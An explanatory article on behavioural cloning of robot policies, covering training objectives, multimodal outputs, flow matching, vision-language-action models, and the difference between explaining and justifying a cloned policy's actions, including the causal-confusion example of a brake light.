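# Behavioural cloning of robot policies and explaining their actions from the training demonstrations

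## How behavioural cloning turns demonstrations into a robot policy

Behavioural cloning trains a robot controller to copy what people did. A person performs a task, usually by steering the robot, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands at each moment. A learning algorithm then fits a function, called a policy, to the recordings, so that similar sensor readings lead to similar commands. The policy can then control the robot without a person. Behavioural cloning is a form of imitation learning, which *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. Other authors call the field learning from demonstration or apprenticeship learning.

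An observation is everything the controller receives at one moment, which may include camera images, joint angles and a written instruction. An action is the command sent to the motors, such as a target position for every joint. The policy, written π, is the function from observations to actions. A demonstration is a recording of the observations and actions at each step as an expert does the task. A rollout is one run of the trained policy. During a rollout, the policy's own actions affect what it observes next, whereas the expert's actions led to the observations in the demonstrations.

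### Recording the demonstrations

Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot with a joystick, a keyboard, a virtual-reality controller or a pair of small "leader" arms whose movements the robot's arms follow. A scripted program or an already trained policy can also provide demonstrations (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

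When a person teleoperates a robot, every recorded action is a command the robot can execute. Film of a person's bare hands doesn't guarantee this. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn that the robot may be unable to do what the human did, because their bodies differ. Film also contains no motor commands, which behavioural cloning in the strict sense requires, so an algorithm has to infer them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis put methods that do this in a separate class, "implicit imitation".

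Teleoperation records pairs of observations and actions, but not how the expert chose each action. This format is convenient for training but makes it harder to find the reason for an action later. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the example of a vehicle at a crossroads, where the recording contains only "turn right" even if the driver was torn and would have turned left one time in five. Recordings also include irrelevant information. As Gammelli and colleagues observe, not every sensor measurement in a demonstration matters for the task, and picking out the relevant ones is a central difficulty of behavioural cloning.

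### The training objective

Take fifty demonstrations of picking up a cup, each twenty seconds long, with fifty readings a second. That makes 1,000 pairs per demonstration and 50,000 in all. Write M for the total, oᵢ for the i-th observation and aᵢ for the action the person took there. The policy has adjustable numbers, its parameters θ; in a neural network these run from thousands to billions. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss

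L(θ) = (1/M) Σᵢ ℓ(aᵢ, f(oᵢ, θ)),

where f(oᵢ, θ) is the policy's output and ℓ measures how far that output lies from the recorded action.

There are two standard choices of ℓ. If the policy outputs a single action μ(o, θ), the usual loss is the squared error:

ℓ = ‖aᵢ − μ(oᵢ, θ)‖².

If the policy outputs a probability for each possible action, the loss is the negative log-likelihood:

ℓ = −ln π(aᵢ | oᵢ, θ).

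Under the negative log-likelihood, a policy that gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. If the policy's output is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and a fixed spread σ, the negative log-likelihood of a one-number action a is (a − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so minimising it gives the same answer as minimising the squared error. Using squared error therefore amounts to assuming that the right actions cluster around one value.

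Training then runs as follows, in Santana's account of the procedure.

1. Flatten the demonstrations into one pool of M observation–action pairs and shuffle it.
2. Draw a small batch of pairs, say 64, and compute the policy's output for each observation.
3. Average the loss over the batch and compute its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest.
4. Move the parameters a small step the other way: θ ← θ − α∇L, with α the step size.
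5. Repeat, usually for many passes through the pool.

The log-likelihood form treats the pairs as independent, which they are not, because two frames a fiftieth of a second apart are nearly identical. Santana accepts this as a simplification that shuffled batches make less harmful. Shuffling also affects explanation, because each update combines 64 pairs from across the pool and the finished parameters don't record what each demonstration contributed. An ordinary cloned policy doesn't need its demonstrations after training, so the engineers could delete them without changing the robot's movements.

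During deployment, the robot repeatedly reads its sensors, computes an action with the policy, and carries it out with its motors, which changes the world it senses next. New observations change the next action but not the policy's parameters. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to separate execution from training. A single image can't show some things, such as how fast the cup is sliding, so engineers commonly give the policy the last few observations together. Small errors can carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covers, a problem called covariate shift.

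The training objective measures only how closely the policy's commands match the recorded ones, not whether the robot completes a task such as picking up a cup. The policy will succeed at the task only if the demonstrator did and the policy's remaining errors happen to be harmless. A policy can have a very low average loss and still close its gripper a centimetre too early every time.

### One obstacle and two ways round it

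A small example shows how a policy can be close to the demonstrations and still fail. A robot drives towards a post in the middle of a corridor. Its action is one number, the steering command, where −1 takes it past the post on the left, +1 takes it past on the right, and 0 takes it straight into the post. The demonstrators, who made no mistakes, went left in half of the demonstrations and right in the other half. The observation just before the swerve is the same in all of them.

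A policy trained on squared error has to output one number c for this observation. Its average loss is

½(c + 1)² + ½(c − 1)² = c² + 1.

The minimum lies at c = 0, where the loss is 1. Either safe action has a loss of 2, so a successfully trained robot hits the post. More demonstrations in the same proportions would leave the minimum at 0. Switching to the absolute error, which Gammelli and colleagues list among the common choices, doesn't help either. Its average is 1 for every c from −1 to +1, so the collision has the same loss as the safe actions. A single Gaussian with an adjustable spread fits best with mean 0 and spread 1, which again makes the collision the most probable action.

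**Mixture outputs.** An output that can represent two separate answers fixes this. The simplest version divides the steering range into bins (left, straight, right) and gives each a probability. Maximising log-likelihood on these demonstrations gives probabilities of ½, 0 and ½. For continuous actions, the output can be a mixture of Gaussians, with one centred at −1, another at +1 and a weight of ½ on each. If each Gaussian has a spread of 0.1, the average loss is about −0.69, against 1.42 for the best single Gaussian. (The loss can be negative because a narrow Gaussian can have a density above 1.) The designer must choose the number of Gaussians in advance, which is easy for steering around one post but much harder for a robot with fourteen joints handling a pile of laundry.

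**Action chunks.** A policy that can represent both ways around the post may still fail to commit to one. Suppose it chooses left or right with equal probability at every step, and the view barely changes over the first ten steps. The chance that all ten choices agree is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 512, so the robot will probably move back and forth in front of the post. This is the worst case, because the first few steps to one side usually change the view enough to break the tie. A policy can avoid the problem by drawing an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. Tony Zhao and colleagues popularised the technique in 2023 with ALOHA, a pair of low-cost teleoperated arms, using chunks of up to 100 commands, or about two seconds of motion. Chunks do not fix the averaging problem, because the mean of a whole path to the left and a whole path to the right is a path into the post.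 A robot working through a chunk also reacts late to anything new. It can compute the next chunk while it executes the current one, but then, as Gao and colleagues point out, someone has to decide when a new observation should override the older plan.

Most recent policies produce their chunks by diffusion or flow matching, which start from random noise and turn it into an action in several steps. In a diffusion policy, which Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced in 2023, training adds noise to recorded chunks and teaches a network to predict that noise, given the observation. At deployment, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Flow matching is similar but uses simpler arithmetic, which can be followed by hand in the post example.

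Take a recorded action A, draw a random number ε from a standard Gaussian, and mix them:

x = τA + (1 − τ)ε.

At τ = 0 the mixture x is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded action. The network receives x, τ and the observation, and learns to predict A − ε, the velocity that carries the noise to the action. At deployment the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps, often about ten, from τ = 0 to τ = 1.

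The loss for that prediction is again the squared error, so the network still learns an average. This average does not cause the same crash because it covers only the recorded actions that could have produced the present x, and these become fewer as the noise shrinks. At τ = 0, x carries no information about the side, so left and right average to 0. At τ = 0.5, a sample at x = 0.5 more likely came from a right-hand demonstration, so the average recorded action is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 and the sample drifts right. At τ = 0.9, the same x gives an average of almost exactly 1. A sample ends at +1 if its initial noise was above zero and at −1 if it was below.

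Suppose the robot passed the post on the left in one particular rollout. The demonstrations explain why both sides were available and why the middle was ruled out, but the sign of a random number determined which side the robot took. An explanation that cites only left-hand demonstrations omits this random choice, however similar those demonstrations look to the present scene.

### Three other ways to get a controller

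An engineer could instead write the policy by hand, using rules such as "if a post stands within a metre, steer left". Anyone can then explain an action by reading the condition that triggered it. But somebody has to foresee every situation and specify what to do in it, which Gammelli and colleagues call sometimes intractable. It is nearly always intractable when the input is a camera image with a million pixels.

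In reinforcement learning, the engineer specifies a reward, for instance +10 for reaching the end of the corridor and −100 for touching the post, and the robot tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more. It would learn to pass the post on one side or the other, and it could end up better than any demonstrator, which is not generally the aim of cloning. But it needs a lot of trial and error. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis speak of thousands or millions of steps, and on real hardware a failed attempt can break something or leave the robot stuck. The reward is also hard to write, and a robot may collect it in a way nobody wanted. Where a good simulator makes many attempts practical and safe, Gammelli and colleagues think reinforcement learning may well be the better choice.

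Inverse reinforcement learning, the remaining alternative, uses the same demonstrations as cloning to find a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, and then computes a policy that maximises that reward. For the corridor, it might recover "get to the far end and do not touch the post", which makes left and right equally good and the middle bad, with no averaging. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe cloning as learning how the expert solves a task and inverse reinforcement learning as trying to find out why, which they say gives a deeper kind of interpretability.

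Many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every possible behaviour optimal. An algorithm that infers a reward from demonstrations must therefore make assumptions to choose one, so its result is a hypothesis about why the demonstrator acted that way, though it can still be useful. A cloned policy provides no such hypothesis because its training never represented a purpose.

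### Pole balancing and ALVINN

Behavioural cloning began partly as a way of getting explanations. In 1990 Donald Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie recorded people balancing a simulated pole on a moving cart, and used a program to derive decision rules from the recordings. People who can balance a pole generally cannot say how they do it. The researchers hoped the rules would put this skill into words, and they chose a form of policy that a person could read. Two years later, researchers applied the method to a flight simulator.

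The other line of work used neural networks. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, built at Carnegie Mellon University and published in 1989, steered a van along a path through the campus woods at about half a metre per second. Its network took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarse laser range image as input, and had 29 intermediate units and 45 output units, each of which stood for one steering direction. The first version learned from artificial road images labelled with the correct steering, while later versions learned from a few minutes of a person's driving.

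ALVINN's output already avoided the crash in the corridor. The network was trained to produce a small hill of activation centred on the correct direction, rather than a single steering number, and the van steered by the middle of the hill around the highest peak. Two hills, one for each branch of a fork, would therefore not have merged into a course between the branches. The drawback is that nobody can read a steering rule off ALVINN's 29 intermediate units, and today's policies, with billions of parameters, are no easier to read.

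### Cloning in the robot models of 2026

The leading general-purpose robot policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs). These are large models that take in images and an instruction and output robot actions. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text, which can already recognise a watering can or parse "the green bin", and then train it on robot demonstrations with the cloning objective. Some VLAs sort action values into discrete bins and predict the bins as a language model predicts words, which uses the log-likelihood form of the objective. Others add a flow-matching component that outputs chunks of actions.

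Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, has published its training methods in some detail. Its 2024 model, π0, joined a pretrained vision-language model to a flow-matching component, trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, and produced actions in chunks of 50. The next model, π0.5, added web data to the training mix and learned to predict the next subtask in words before producing actions. In November 2025 the company added a form of reinforcement learning that started from a policy trained on demonstrations and used people's corrections and the robot's own attempts.

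Google DeepMind discloses less about training. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the July announcement of that model family, describes a VLA that controls a whole humanoid, including a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, but does not explain how the company trained it. The model card for the smaller on-device version (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists images, text and robot sensor data as training data. Parada reports that the on-device model adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 "examples". She does not name the method, but the number suggests cloning. Google's first Gemini Robotics model, in 2025, learned new short tasks by fine-tuning on as few as 100 demonstrations, and a couple of hundred attempts would be very little for reinforcement learning on an unfamiliar body.

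Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced the successor on 10 November 2026 as the company's most capable VLA, with gains in dexterity, reliability and safety. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, again lists inputs, outputs and abilities but no training recipe, so the share of cloning in it is unknown, though probably large. According to Gao and colleagues, current robots learn physical behaviour from demonstrations across many robots, simulated interaction and feedback from real execution. In the recipes that companies have published, training starts with demonstrations, and the other sources are used to refine the resulting behaviour.

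These additions make a VLA's actions harder to explain from demonstrations. When a VLA reaches for the green bin, its ability to recognise the bin may come from web images, the reach from teleoperated demonstrations and the final adjustment from reinforcement learning, so a list of demonstrations can account for only part of the action. According to the product page, the robot can also explain its approach while it acts. In Gemini Robotics 2, however, the model that plans and talks to people is separate from the VLA that moves the joints, so the planner's explanation may describe the plan accurately without describing what produced the movement.

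## Explaining an action and justifying it

Someone who asks why a robot did something may want to know what produced the action, whether the action was right, or what would have made the robot act differently. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for the others.

Philosophers distinguish the reasons that favour an action from the reasons that explain why somebody did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may be right because it will reduce child obesity, even if ministers introduced it to profit from their investments in a maker of low-sugar drinks. AI researchers draw this distinction less consistently. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey article's view that a justification explains why a decision is good, whether or not it does so by explaining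 how the system reached it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that people who ask "why?" about a machine's decision want reasons as well as causes. If that is right, a purely causal account will leave many of them dissatisfied, even if it is accurate.

### A pause with a cause and no justification

Suppose a person records fifty demonstrations of a robot putting a cup on a shelf. In one of them, the phone rings when the cup is halfway there. The demonstrator lets go of the controls, talks for thirty seconds and then finishes the task. The camera records only the robot and the shelf, without sound. After training, the robot stops halfway to the shelf on every run.

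One long pause in the demonstrations can make the robot stop or slow down at the same point. At fifty readings a second, the phone call adds 1,500 readings of "stay still" at the halfway point. If the arm normally passes that point in a tenth of a second, the fifty demonstrations together add only 250 readings of "keep moving". So six in seven of the actions recorded there are "stay still". A policy that sees one image at a time and minimises the absolute error will output the median action, which is to stay still. The image then doesn't change, so the robot never leaves. A policy trained on squared error will output the mean action and move past at a seventh of the normal speed.

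The robot holds the cup in mid-air because, in a demonstration a week earlier, the demonstrator let go of the controls when the phone rang. This explains the pause, but nothing about the task justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reason as a relation between a fact, an agent and an action, so the ringing phone can be a good reason for the demonstrator to stop without being a reason for the robot to do so.

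Deleting the thirty seconds from the recording would have prevented the pause. With the absolute error, so would shortening the call to four seconds, because the 250 moving readings would then have outnumbered the 200 still ones. Pushing the arm past the halfway point would also free it. These facts help an engineer who has already decided that the pause is a fault, but they don't show that it is one.

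An action can also have a justification that played no part in producing it. If the cup is full of coffee, slowing down halfway lets the liquid settle before the robot sets the cup down. That would justify the robot slowing to a seventh of its normal speed, even though it does so because of a phone call during a demonstration.

Real policies do reproduce pauses. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) trained policies for nine simulated two-armed tasks, with 214 to 616 human demonstrations of each. Their main policy, trained with a loss equivalent to the absolute error, stopped moving at some point in 84.9% of its failed runs. Its actions varied much less where it had stopped than elsewhere, which suggests that it kept predicting the same useless action, as in the cup example, rather than switching between several.

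These demonstrators slowed down before difficult movements, such as grasping a glass, so many of their pauses had a justification. The researchers tried removing the small actions from the training data and letting the robot execute longer stretches of each action chunk before taking a new observation. Idling then appeared in only 3.5% of failed runs, but overall performance often got worse, perhaps because the robot had lost examples of precise work. Removing only the pointless pauses is difficult because a motionless arm looks much the same in the data whatever the reason for it.

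Chen and colleagues also found that a real three-fingered hand idled in 90% of its failures at plugging in a connector, although its training data contained no pauses. The data came from a simulated expert trained by reinforcement learning, and the researchers attribute the idling to differences between the simulation and the real world. Two pauses that look identical can therefore have different causes, and finding a similar pause in the demonstrations would be only a first clue to the cause.

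### Why a cloned policy need not contain a justification

The phone call is an unusual accident, but training handles a sensible pause in exactly the same way. This suggests a more general argument.

1. To justify an action is to show that it serves a goal or follows a norm.
2. The cloning loss measures agreement with recorded actions, and contains no term for a goal or a norm.
3. Training therefore does not require the policy to represent a goal or a norm, so the policy need not contain a justification for what it does.

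The conclusion is modest: some cloned policies may represent goals anyway. Each step still faces a reasonable objection.

The norms in step 1 can be everyday rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the rule of etiquette that makes a handshake the right greeting in Britain, and a household robot might have to follow a rule like "keep the cup upright". But people often justify an action by appealing to somebody who knows better, without citing a goal or norm. A trainee cook may say she heats the pan before adding the oil because the chef always does. This is a decent answer if the chef is good, and it seems a robot cloned from an excellent demonstrator could have the same justification.

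The demonstrator's skill justifies relying on the robot, provided tests show that the robot is reliable too. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls this epistemic justification, which rests on the reliability of a model's output and applies to the use of the model as a whole, not to an individual decision. If a robot shelves 98 cups out of 100, its owner has good reason to keep using it. The owner therefore has an excuse when the robot drops a cup, but that doesn't make dropping the cup right.

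A demonstrator's expertise is also evidence that there was a reason for the action. Many of the pauses in Chen and colleagues' demonstrations had one, so trusting the demonstrators would often have been correct. But the trainee cook can ask the chef for the reason. Someone who has only the recordings knows at most that there probably was one, and would have assumed the same about the pause for the phone call.

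Against step 2, one can point out that a vision-language-action model receives an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", which states a goal. Gao and colleagues include such task conditions in their definition of behavioural cloning. With gᵢ for the instruction that accompanies the i-th pair, the loss becomes

ℓ = −ln π(aᵢ | oᵢ, gᵢ).

The goal is now an input to the policy, but the loss still doesn't measure whether the robot achieves it. All 1,750 readings at the halfway point have the same instruction, so six in seven of the actions are still "stay still". The instruction is more useful to a person judging the robot, who can now see that stopping forever doesn't put the cup on the shelf. They can use it to judge the whole task, but it usually won't specify individual steps, such as how fast to approach or which way to go around the kettle.

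Step 3 faces the most serious objection, which is that a network may learn about goals because they help it predict actions. Bratko observes in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* that an operator's action depends on both the current goal and the state of the machine, but the goal "only exists in the operator's brain" and is missing from the recording. A network that could infer the goal would predict the operator's actions better and so reach a lower loss. It seems plausible that large policies trained on many tasks infer goals to some extent.

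A cloned policy doesn't necessarily represent a goal. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes clones that flew a simulated aircraft with "no representation of goals", using only rules that turned instrument readings into control settings. Whether a particular neural network represents a goal is an empirical question that good imitation alone doesn't settle.

Even a network that inferred goals might not have a justification for its actions, because the goals that best predict a demonstrator's actions are the ones the demonstrator had. An ideal predictor of the cup recordings would infer that the demonstrator wanted to answer the phone. It would then pause because it represented that goal, but the pause would be no better justified than before.

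An observer can instead attribute goals to a policy from outside. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a method that records how often an agent moves from one state to another. The analyst proposes a goal, and the method calculates the probability that the agent will achieve it from its present state. Montese calls this probability the agent's intention. On data from real driving scenes, the method can give the explanation that a car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions.

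Such an explanation may be a good summary of the behaviour, but the analyst supplied the goal, and the controller may contain nothing that corresponds to it. Montese also notes that the probability doesn't separate how much the agent's choices favour the goal from how easy the goal is to achieve in those surroundings. The phone pause would also leave the measure unchanged, provided the robot eventually moved on, because a robot that waits thirty seconds and then shelves the cup is just as likely to succeed as one that doesn't wait.

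Hand-written programs can also lack justifications for their actions. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) pointed out that programs could report what they did by translating their own code into English, but could not show why it was reasonable. Programmers need that knowledge only while they write the program, and it does not appear in the code. One remedy, proposed in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), is an architecture that stores reasons explicitly and prioritizes them when they conflict, so that the inference from reasons to action justifies the action. But somebody has to supply those reasons, and skilled demonstrators often can't say how they do what they do, whereas programmers can usually say why they wrote a rule.

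### Using clones to describe human skill

Many early researchers hoped that cloning would help with this. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, discusses "sub-cognitive" skills, which people perform without conscious thought. Some crane operators, for instance, move loads much better than their colleagues, and better than automated systems, but can't explain how. Like the pole-balancing researchers of 1990, Sammut wanted rules that people could read, and he thought they might also improve training. He left out neural networks because their output was often difficult to interpret.

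*Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) reports that automatic pilots cloned from a person's recorded flying held a simulated F-16 under tighter control than that person had. Researchers call this the clean-up effect. Bain and Sammut also saw it, and think the learning program had pruned away the effects of inconsistent and inattentive actions.

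A phone call could remain in the data after that kind of cleaning if it filled most of the recording at one point, as in the cup example. In the original flight recordings, a call would have produced almost no readings, because the computer logged one only when the pilot changed a control. Whether a policy learns a demonstrator's lapse can therefore depend on how often the computer takes a reading.

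Bratko's experiment with students shows how hard it is to put such a skill into words. Eight students practised balancing a simulated pole on a cart. They saw only four moving bars and did not know what the bars represented. Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write down their method as a computer program. After about a week they had several programs, typically about thirty lines long, but none completed the task, for which a single line of standard control theory is enough.

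One of the two students then applied a learning program to recordings of his own balancing, this time knowing what the system was, and obtained several controllers that could balance the pole. Bratko looked closely at one of them and found that it reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as the student did, and that its movements looked more like those of the textbook formula. It was therefore a poor description of how the student balanced the pole.

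People can also reach the same result by different methods. In the flight-simulator experiment, pilots could hold a constant altitude by adjusting the throttle, since more speed gives more lift and lets the aircraft climb even with its nose level. Or they could regularly adjust the elevators, the control surfaces that tilt the nose up or down. Bain and Sammut describe the throttle method as the preferred one.

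A pilot who controls altitude with the throttle and one who uses the elevator could both justify a correction by saying that it keeps the aircraft at 2,000 feet. But what produced the correction would be different for each pilot, and so would what might have changed it. If the throttle jammed, for example, only the pilot who uses the elevator could carry on as usual. Because of such differences in style, the researchers trained a separate clone for each pilot. A clone of the first pilot uses the throttle because that pilot did, and its rules don't include the goal that both methods serve.

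### Learning the goals separately

Bain and Sammut concluded that the original clones were brittle and difficult to understand, and they thought this was partly because the clones did not represent goals. A clone that doesn't represent how an action achieves a goal can't choose a different action in a new situation.

One early alternative was to ask the expert for more information. In a system called CHURPS, the expert rates from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affects each quantity that matters, and a program works out which control to use, including when another has failed. Bain and Sammut report that the CHURPS controllers were smoother and more robust than the clones. But the method required a hand-built rating table and a much more careful statement of the goals for each stage of the flight.

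Bain and Sammut's system, GRAIL, learns two sets of rules from the recordings. The goal rules set a target, such as how far the nose should point up at a given height and distance from the runway. The effect rules describe what each control does. In one example, an elevator setting of −0.28 raises the nose at a rate of 3 units, and a setting of −0.19 at a rate of 1. The controller subtracts the present angle from the target angle and picks the setting whose effect is closest to the required change. An engineer can check separately whether the target is sensible and whether the action helps to reach it.

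| Stage of the flight | Original clone, lines of code | GRAIL, lines of code | Recorded flights used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 221 | 65 | 30 for the original, 1 for GRAIL |
| Landing | 8,542 | 680 | 30 for the original, 5 for GRAIL |

The rules are much shorter, though 680 lines still take time to read. GRAIL also needed fewer flights, partly because it sampled each flight at a fixed rate, which gave it more examples per flight. But unlike the original method, it had not yet landed the aircraft, and Bain and Sammut had no firm evidence that it was more robust.

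*Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (Isaac and Sammut, 2003) describes a system that learned goal settings separately from the skill of achieving them. The system flew manoeuvres in a realistic simulator with turbulence, and the researchers could reuse these manoeuvres on a flight path that included new ones. An ordinary clone has no separate goal settings to swap in this way. Isaac and Sammut also improved performance by allowing for the pilots' reaction times and their habit of anticipating the next goal.

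Bratko, meanwhile, had replaced the numbers in the student's recordings with signs (positive, zero or negative) and added the direction of the previous push. Operators can't read off exact speeds and angles, so a faithful description of their skill shouldn't depend on them. A learning program used the converted recordings to derive a strategy that fits in a sentence: keep pushing left while the pole rotates left, continue as it swings back until it is nearly upright, and do the same in mirror image on the right.

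The resulting controller moved much more like the student than the numerical one did, and it still worked when Bratko changed the starting position or the properties of the pole and cart. But it came only partly from the recordings. The learned rules didn't specify exactly when to switch direction, so Bratko settled this by experiment, along with the rules for moving the cart sideways. The evidence that the controller resembled the student is a comparison of graphs of their movements, which other strategies might have fitted just as well.

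In 2004 these two ideas came together in an aircraft controller. Šuc, Bratko and Sammut, in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, call an ordinary clone a direct controller, because it goes straight from the state to an action. Their indirect controller first works out a desired state from rules learned from the pilots. It then uses a learned model of the aircraft to find the action that leads closest to it:

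action = the A that minimises the difference between model(state, A) and the desired state.

The pilots had to fly through eight square "windows" in the sky and land. Under the learned steering rules, the aircraft should bank further left the further left the next window lies, and climb more steeply the higher it lies. These rules don't specify how much to bank or climb, so the researchers generated 50 random sets of numerical functions that obeyed the rules and a few common-sense constraints. Of these, 27 completed the flight entirely or partially. Partial success meant landing safely after flying through at least five windows and missing the others by less than 100 feet.

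Šuc and colleagues then gave harder tasks to ten clones that had completed the whole flight. All ten still succeeded at least partially in turbulence, and eight did so on a new route with a climbing right turn, which no pilot had flown in the recordings. These results are impressive for such short rules, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the ten clones had already passed the original test and the researchers did not test a direct controller in the same conditions.

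The benefit for explanation is clearer. When this controller banks left, an engineer can say that the next window is on the left and that the model predicts the bank will bring the aircraft closer to its desired course. This justifies the action, given the goal of reaching the window, and also describes how the controller chose it. The engineer can add that the aircraft would have banked right if the window had been on the right.

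The researchers supplied much of the structure that makes this possible. They placed the windows and chose which quantities the rules should describe, and the rule for airspeed was tied to the original route. A system like GRAIL, which learns its goals from recordings, needs less of this help, but its goals are only as good as the recordings. For example, it could learn from the cup demonstrations that the goal halfway to the shelf is to keep still.

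## Policies that act on the wrong feature

The first clones of human pilots were decision trees that a person could read, and at least one of their rules reversed cause and effect. For *Learning to Fly* (1992), Claude Sammut and colleagues had three pilots each fly a set route 30 times in a simulator. The computer recorded about 90,000 events, with the instrument readings and the pilot's control settings. The researchers divided the flights into stages, and a learning program built a decision tree for each control in each stage. A decision tree is a series of tests, such as whether the airspeed is above 127 knots, that ends in an action.

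One learned rule set the thrust to 100% once the airspeed passed 127 knots. The pilots had opened the throttle first, and the thrust then brought the aircraft up to speed. The rule fits the recordings because full thrust and high airspeed occur together in them. But an aircraft on the runway with only this rule to control its engine would stay there, because the rule supplies thrust only above 127 knots and the aircraft needs thrust to reach that speed.

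The learning program also had a minimum split size, the smallest group of events it would split with another test. With a minimum of 5, a tree can grow branches for a few odd moments in a single flight. When the researchers raised the minimum to 500, they got a simpler rule. A larger minimum makes a tree easier to read by removing details that rest on few events, but it doesn't separate causes from effects. If thousands of events combine full thrust with high airspeed, the tree can include a test on airspeed with either minimum.

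A readable policy may therefore still act for a wrong reason, but reading this one exposed the fault. An engineer who knows that thrust produces speed can spot the mistake in a line of text, whereas the same mistake in a neural network would probably go unnoticed until the network flew the aircraft.

### The brake light

Causal confusion is a policy's reliance on a feature that accompanies the expert's action in the data but did not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, while network B sees the images with the dashboard covered. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Both reach a low training error, but only B drives well, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

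Some invented numbers show why training would favour the light. Suppose a recording has 200 frames, and the driver brakes for a pedestrian in frames 101 to 150. The light follows the brake by one frame, so it is on in frames 102 to 151. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in frames 101 and 151, an error rate of 1%. A rule that looks for pedestrians but misses them in one braking frame out of ten is wrong in 2.5% of frames. The light rule has the lower error, but on the road it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

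Engineers normally catch bad rules by testing a policy on held-out demonstrations. That doesn't work here, because the expert was also driving in those demonstrations, so the light followed the brake in them too. The rule would again be right 99% of the time, however many demonstrations they collected. The link breaks only when the policy drives, because its own actions then determine whether the light comes on. This is a case of covariate shift, which low error on the demonstrations cannot rule out.

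An experiment on the driver could. In the invented recording, the driver is braking in 49 of the 50 frames in which the light is on:

P(brake | light on) = 98%.

Now suppose somebody switches the light on by hand at random moments. The driver pays no attention to it and brakes as often as before, in 50 frames out of 200:

P(brake | do(light on)) = 25%.

The "do" marks an intervention, in which somebody sets a feature instead of observing it. Ordinary cloning estimates probabilities given observed features, but a policy that chooses its own actions needs probabilities under interventions. De Haan and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that a learner can answer all questions about interventions correctly only if it has identified the true causes of the expert's actions.

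### When more information makes a policy worse

Covering the dashboard improves the driving, although it takes information away. De Haan and colleagues tested for this effect in five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each task had an "original" version and a "confounded" version, in which the clone also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in the input or as a symbol drawn on the screen.

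All the clones predicted the expert's actions in unseen demonstrations almost perfectly. With enough demonstrations, the original clones approached the expert's score. The confounded clones either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, the confounded clone played worse than the original clone, although it had a lower prediction error on unseen demonstrations.

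The researchers had planted the misleading feature themselves, so these results show that causal confusion can happen, but not how common it is. For a more natural case, they cite a 2019 driving study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Wang and colleagues compared a policy that received the car's recent positions with one that did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. Overfitting would not explain this, because an overfitted policy does worse on held-out data. However, Wang and colleagues did not attribute the result to causal confusion, and nobody tested which feature their policy relied on.

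### Finding the causes by intervention

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose learning a policy for every possible set of causes and then finding out which one works. The method assumes that the observation is already a list of n separate features, so a candidate causal graph G is a list of n ones and zeros. If the features are the pedestrian, the road and the brake light, G = (1, 1, 0) stands for the hypothesis that the driver responds to the pedestrian and the road but not to the brake light.

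Training 2ⁿ separate networks would be impractical, so a single network learns all the policies together. For each training example, the program draws a random G, sets the features marked 0 to zero, and gives the network the remaining features along with G itself:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G),

where X is the list of features and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. After training, an engineer can switch any feature off by changing G.

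The next step is to choose G, which requires the policy to act. In the first version of the method, the program does the following.

1. Draw a graph G, with a preference for those that have looked good so far.
2. Run the policy for that graph through a whole episode and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression that gives each feature a weight w, according to whether including it went with a higher reward.
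4. Update the preferences, so that the probability of G is proportional to exp(w · G), and repeat.

The regression makes the search feasible because 30 features give over a billion possible graphs but only 30 weights to estimate. The second version uses the expert's answers instead of measured reward. It runs a mixture of the policies and picks out the situations in which their actions differ most, and the expert says what to do in each.

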